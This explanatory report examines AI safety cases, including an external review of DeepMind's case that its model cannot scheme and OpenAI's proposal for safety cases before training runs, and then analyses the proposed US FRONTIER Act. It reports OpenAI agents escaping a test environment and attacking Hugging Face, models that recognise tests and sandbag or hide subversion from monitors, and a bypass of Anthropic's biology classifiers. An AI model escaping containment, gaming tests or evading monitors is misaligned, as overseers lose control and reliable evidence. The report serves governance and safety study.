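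The developer must also decide how much risk to accept. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out a difficulty in applying this standard to AI. Engineers normally weigh the probability of a harm against its severity, but the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny probability of it looks unacceptable.

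### Nuclear reactors and oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to offshore oil after an explosion and fire destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the explosion. Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards, controlled them and provided a refuge for workers in an emergency.

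The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 barred operators from running a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. Operators could choose how to control a hazard, which suited platforms with very different designs, but the regulator could reject a case that did not convince it.

### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with a team at the Ministry of Defence, but the case did not identify the design flaws that made the fire possible.

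Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this belief. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified".

Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Kierans and colleagues cite a similar finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese officials and nuclear companies followed formal procedures while avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge". AI developers face the same temptation, since a company that has announced a release date has a strong reason to conclude that its model is ready.

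Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but an influential AI paper later proposed reviewing them alongside safety cases.

### The idea reaches AI

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published by Joshua Clymer and colleagues in March 2024, describes four arguments that a developer could make: that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable.

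*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, followed in October and considered how companies could use safety cases in their own decisions and governments could use them in regulation. Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future models would depend on research breakthroughs. The UK institute made safety cases a research priority the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

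Feakins and colleagues, specialists in safety assurance, think this work uses the name "safety case" but too little of the method. In their field, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature focuses instead on whether to release a finished model. Airliners are safe partly because of thousands of design decisions, and a manufacturer could not justify selling one merely because it had not crashed during tests.

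Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, argues that writing safety cases leads companies to reason badly and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. They disagree partly about whether companies will write proper cases, and the Nimrod safety case shows that even experienced companies may not.

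### A review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers assessed it.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm ($H$). It would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans ($S$), and it would need enough awareness of its own situation ($A$). DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them:

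$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the two premises. The reviewers disputed the first, citing cases of serious harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A model with access to similar systems might do comparable damage with one bad change that somebody approved.

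The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to set one because DeepMind had not defined the term.

The case omitted other basic facts. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered the language model alone or also the tools connected to it. DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it as a research exercise.

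The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. Developers want models to understand their own situation because this makes them more useful, so DeepMind was working to improve an ability that, according to its safety case, was lacking. The reviewers recommended that such a case specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

They still praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They could criticize it because the company had stated its premises, whereas a list of test scores would have given them much less to dispute.

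### Anthropic's risk reports

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report of this kind on whether its models might sabotage the company's work and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

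Its 2026 policy made regular risk reports mandatory. These reports are closer to safety cases than ordinary system cards are, because they use evidence to reach a conclusion about risk. They also give outsiders a specific argument to test. METR, for example, criticised the evidence and reasoning in the February report.

Anthropic still decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its own argument is good enough. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic does not need METR's acceptance to release a model.

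### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to complete "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI treated that as a longer-term aim, calling it an "aspirational north star".

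Applying the requirement to training addresses part of the criticism that AI safety cases start too late. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission during training, when a safety case written only for release would not yet have existed.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
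3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The compulsory dissent is a sensible defence against the Nimrod problem, because somebody must argue that the run is unsafe. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management could not decide alone. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

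By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its new processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

The outside assessments that OpenAI announced that month are meant to complement these cases. thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine:

- Training did not reward models for subverting controls.
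- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could subvert its controls without leaving signs in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence.

### What the law requires

No frontier AI law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a safety case by name. The closest in content is the justification for release in the EU Code's Model Report. However, a company can release its model without the AI Office's approval, whereas the offshore regulations of 1992 made the operator wait until its safety case was accepted.

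OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Its safety cases for training are also voluntary and go beyond what the law requires.

A legal duty to write safety cases would achieve little unless regulators could stop a developer whose case failed. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. None fully specified when a stopped system could resume. Safety cases could fill that gap, because the developer would have to show that it had corrected the fault before restarting.

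By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common standards under which companies would show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

They propose measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that controls the measurement triggering its duty to prove safety can delay that duty by understating its model's capability.

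### A worked example from biology

A developer might claim that its model gives novices no material help with dangerous biology. A safety case for that claim could look like this:

| Part | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not materially increase a novice's chance of completing dangerous laboratory work |
| Argument | Novices fail mainly because they lack practical skill, and advice from the model does not make up for this |
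| Evidence | A randomised trial, in which chance decides who can use AI |
| Assumptions | The trial's harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones, and the new model is no more helpful than those in the trial |
| Possible defeaters | The trial was too small to detect a real effect, or people with some training benefit more than novices |

The best available evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of 153 people published in February 2026. It compared novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

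At first sight, this supports the claim. But the percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The usual rough formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a difference, in percentage points, of

$$-1.4 \pm 1.96 \times 3.8 \approx -8.8 \text{ to } +6.1$$

The result is therefore compatible with AI making novices much less successful or nearly doubling their success rate, from 6.6% to about 12.7%.

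The researchers also estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical individual task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, an estimated 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect, but that finding would not rule out a large one.

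To support the claim, the developer would first have to define "material" help. Suppose it counted help as material if it raised the success rate by at least half. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 2,700 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase. Even detecting a doubling with the same 80% chance would take about 640 people. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured progress on easier steps, but they would then have to show that progress on those steps predicts success at the whole task.

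The trial also tested models from mid-2025, a problem that a larger trial would not solve. A newer model might help a novice recognise and correct mistakes that the older ones missed. The developer would need to repeat the trial with its current model, ideally with the safeguards off, and include people who have some scientific training. Between full trials it could use quicker tests, provided that scores on those tests had previously predicted laboratory results. Those tests would still be weak evidence about a model that scored far above any in the trials.

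If the evidence remained inconclusive, the developer could argue instead that its safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous help, though this argument must assume that nobody steals the weights. Perez describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access, citing a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and already known, but trained a new classifier to block it before access was fully restored. A case based on safeguards therefore needs evidence from skilled people trying to defeat them, and a plan for what happens when someone succeeds.

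### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could fail on purpose to hide an ability, or it might behave well during the test but cheat in ordinary work. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, call for tracking whether models do this.

This is a strong objection to cases that rely on good behaviour in tests. Records of ordinary use help because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but somebody still has to notice the bad behaviour in them. The problem affects the biology trial less because the trial measures what people achieve, although a model could still give less help than it is able to.

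A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A safety case cannot prevent this, but it can require the developer to state that the safety conclusion depends on the model not having recognised the tests, and to give evidence that it did not. If the developer has no such evidence, a reviewer should give the test results less weight.

### Risks that nobody lists

A safety case can address only the dangers that somebody thought to include, so a team could address every risk on its list and still miss the one that matters. thezvi worries about this in OpenAI's guidelines, which include the question of whether the list of remaining risks is complete.

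Even known risks can fall outside a framework's categories. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noted that the company's framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but not a person misusing a model that also has hidden goals of its own. Clymer and colleagues limited their work to disasters causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which harms count.

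*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and compare their analysis with the developer's. The comparison should catch some omissions, though reviewers with training similar to the developer's may miss the same things.

Incidents can reveal flaws in a safety case if the developer treats them as defeaters, meaning evidence against the case's claims. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in late May, which disproved any argument that the environment would contain them. Under the September guidelines, the company would have had to start its pause plan then, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. thezvi would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if safeguards stop it, because the attempt contradicts a claim that the model is aligned.

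### Speaking up inside the company

Colleagues of the people who write a safety case are usually best placed to find flaws in it. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, according to The News in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In October 2026, he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error, People Matters reports in *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Robinson thinks rules alone will not achieve this. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

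Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whichever account is right, a compulsory dissent is useful only if its author can criticise a senior colleague's project without fearing for their job.

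### Can regulators judge the argument?

A regulator that receives a safety case needs people who can find its weak points. Six people reviewed DeepMind's case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. If eight developers each submitted four cases a year that took this much work to review, a regulator would need about 11 full-time reviewers.

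Governments can afford 11 salaries, but they may struggle to find people who understand both frontier models and safety engineering and do not already work for a developer. The DeepMind review also covered only one risk and was done without internal documents, which would have taken longer to read. A case covering biology, cyberattacks and loss of control would need several kinds of specialist.

Reviewing a safety case can also delay a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A three-month review would have delayed that release even if the reviewers had found nothing wrong. The same six reviewers working full time might have finished in about three weeks, and they could review a case faster still if it changed only part of an earlier one. Faster review would help only if the developer submitted its case while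 it was still training the model.

A regulator can start reviewing safety cases before it has machine-learning expertise by rejecting any that leave out basic information, such as how the company defines severe harm, who will use the model, or what would change the company's mind.

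## The FRONTIER Act and existing federal powers in the United States

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents, publish a safety framework or give an auditor access. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would create all three duties and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. It would also override most of what California, New York and Illinois now require. For now, federal investigators have only the general powers they could use against any company.

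### Investigations by the FTC and the Senate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The FTC can compel a company to answer questions and hand over internal documents, so it can learn far more than a short incident report would contain. But to act against the company, it has to show that what it found involves deception or unfairness. If a developer told customers that its agents could not leave their test environment when it knew they had done so, the FTC could call that deceptive. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a developer that made no such claim.

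Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September over the breach. Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change its safeguards. Democrats take control of the committees in January and will then decide whether to continue the inquiry with subpoenas.

In June 2026, neither the FTC nor the Senate had reason to use these powers on OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew that its agents had reached the internet in late May. A standing duty to report would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident without being asked.

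### Three classes of developer

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill creates three classes of developer and gives each class the duties of the ones below it.

| Class | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
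| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit, registration and summaries of internal risk |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

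The bill's additional duties would apply to some companies below the states' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, such as one with $100 million in revenue over three years while spending $2 billion on AI. But a company that spent $3 billion and had no revenue would have only the basic duties, because the additional ones depend on both revenue and spending.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

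### Transparency and incident reports

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the day it released a new or substantially modified model, with much the same contents as in California. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which California does not require.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. As in New York, they would have 72 hours from when they had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

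The report would give the date, the reason the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but would not have to. The bill includes no general power to subpoena records after an incident.

The bill's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that files a report ten days late could be fined up to $10 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The bill's penalties also apply to smaller frontier developers, unlike those in the state laws.

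### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

The bill uses the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm |
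| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Reportable | Reportable if harm results |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same |

The breach would probably count as a loss of control, because OpenAI did not recognise its own agents as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. The bill does not exempt losses of control during tests, and its reporting form expressly covers internal use.

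OpenAI's one reasonable counterargument would be that the bill never defines "loss of control". Because the company could still switch the agents off, it might say that it had lost track of them but not lost control. That reading seems strained, since a developer cannot switch agents off to stop an attack it has not noticed. Defining the term to include escapes from a test environment would remove the ambiguity.

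If the bill had been in force, a report would have been due by 23 July, three days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. If the agents' takeover of an internal software store, which staff found on 5 July, already counted as a loss of control, an earlier and more useful report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

A report would not have kept the agents contained. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment language to the bill in response to the breach.

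### Frameworks, audits and registration

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment, whereas the state laws let each company decide what to promise.

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor could also see the developer's systems and question its staff. The bill is inconsistent about who receives the full audit report. Under one clause, the Under Secretary receives a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

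Large developers would also register each year, disclose their main owners and pay a fee. A company that ran a frontier model without registering would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, included such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the July bill, an employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence but would have to rely on other laws for any protection from dismissal.

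### The duties of the largest developers

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, whereas the annual audit checks whether a company follows its framework. The organisation would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

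The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident. If the organisation later found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Both sides take account of probability and magnitude, so one natural reading is

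$$\sum_i p_i B_i > \sum_j q_j H_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a benefit worth $B_i$ and $q_j$ the probability of a catastrophe that does harm $H_j$. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Its expected harm would be $5 billion, and it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion.

The model would pass this test even if a cheap safeguard could halve the risk, whereas Britain's rule of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" would normally require the safeguard. The bill also does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer and its customers could receive most of the $20 billion while other people bore the risk.

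Verification organisations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licences if models they had approved proved inadequate, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But each developer would choose its own organisation. If a disaster followed a careless assessment, the organisation could be sued only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct.

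### The emergency authority

Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act against that official's advice. An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs.

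To stop a model, the Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk on the same scale as in the state laws. A developer would have to report an escaped agent even if it had harmed nobody, but the Secretary could stop the model only by showing an imminent risk of much greater harm.

The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
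2. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. If the developer requested a hearing on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, so the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order.

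The developer could not ask a court to lift the provisional order before then, except by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

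Verification organisations would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But they would cover only the very large developers, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass on a worrying incident report from a smaller developer.

The emergency authority would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite a lesser danger to national security, so the legality of a step like the Commerce Department's suspension in June of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models would depend on the reason given for it.

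### What the states would lose and keep

The July bill would displace, or "preempt", some state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

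| State duty | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Ends |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state (all three) | Ends |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use (all three) | Ends |
| Hire an independent auditor each year (Illinois) | Ends |
| Register with the state (New York and Illinois) | Probably ends, because the bill lists registration among the requirements it covers |
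| Protect employees who report dangers (California and Illinois) | Probably survives, because it concerns employment rather than the developer's own reports |
| Rules for auditors (California's SB 813 and AB 1405) | Probably survive, but the state could not make developers hire an auditor |

States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. They could also make rules to regulate companies that use AI, protect children and govern their own purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations, but California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT would have no such right.

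The clause would not block some of the most ambitious state proposals. It covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting, whereas California's November plan also includes minimum safety standards and a power to shut models down. California might therefore be able to order a shutdown even though it could not require a four-point incident form. A court might still strike down the state's shutdown power if it conflicted with the federal one.

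The word "new" causes another difficulty, because states could argue that SB 53 is not new, since it was in force before the bill. The ban on *enforcing* such obligations and the summary from Trahan's office both suggest that the bill does cover SB 53, but clearer drafting would avoid a lawsuit.

A more serious problem is that state duties could end before their federal replacements begin. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so preemption would apparently begin on enactment, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create the federal reporting channel. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, developers might have nobody to send ordinary incident reports to until 31 July. The federal audits would not begin until February 2028. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

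The bill also has no provision for what happens to preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties, for example because compulsory publication violates free speech. States could then remain barred from acting, with no federal duties in place of their own laws.

### One national rule, or several

The bill's supporters want developers to follow one set of rules. Obernolte promises them "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Commenting on the June draft, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, said that fifty different state laws would help China overtake the United States.

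According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the cost of three similar laws that bind only a few developers.

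A better argument for this bill is that its definition would cover escapes that the state laws miss, and a model that escapes in California can do damage anywhere. A national office could also compare reports from every developer in the country.

Opponents reply that states act when Congress does not. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, as rejecting any attempt to "tie the hands of states". Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability".

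Shuler and Carson were criticising the June draft, which would have blocked for three years any state rules on how companies build AI. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. That makes their objection stronger in one respect, because states could not respond in the three areas it covers if the federal rules became outdated.

Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she released a new outline under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. This would remove most of the risk of losing good state rules, although companies would still face some of the variation between states that they dislike. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. New York's law, for instance, matches the bill's 72-hour deadline but defines an incident more narrowly.

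### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The argument does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can preempt state law by statute.

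xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court ruled. None of these measures has removed the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them.

### Rival bills and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 29 November, Trahan had not published the full text of her revised version. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

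Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Developers would have 15 days to report incidents.

Lieu's bill would probably not cover the breach that preceded it. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and most of them used an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act is better designed in this respect.

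Two other proposals are still outlines. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and prove that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced a bipartisan plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

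*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House to override the veto.
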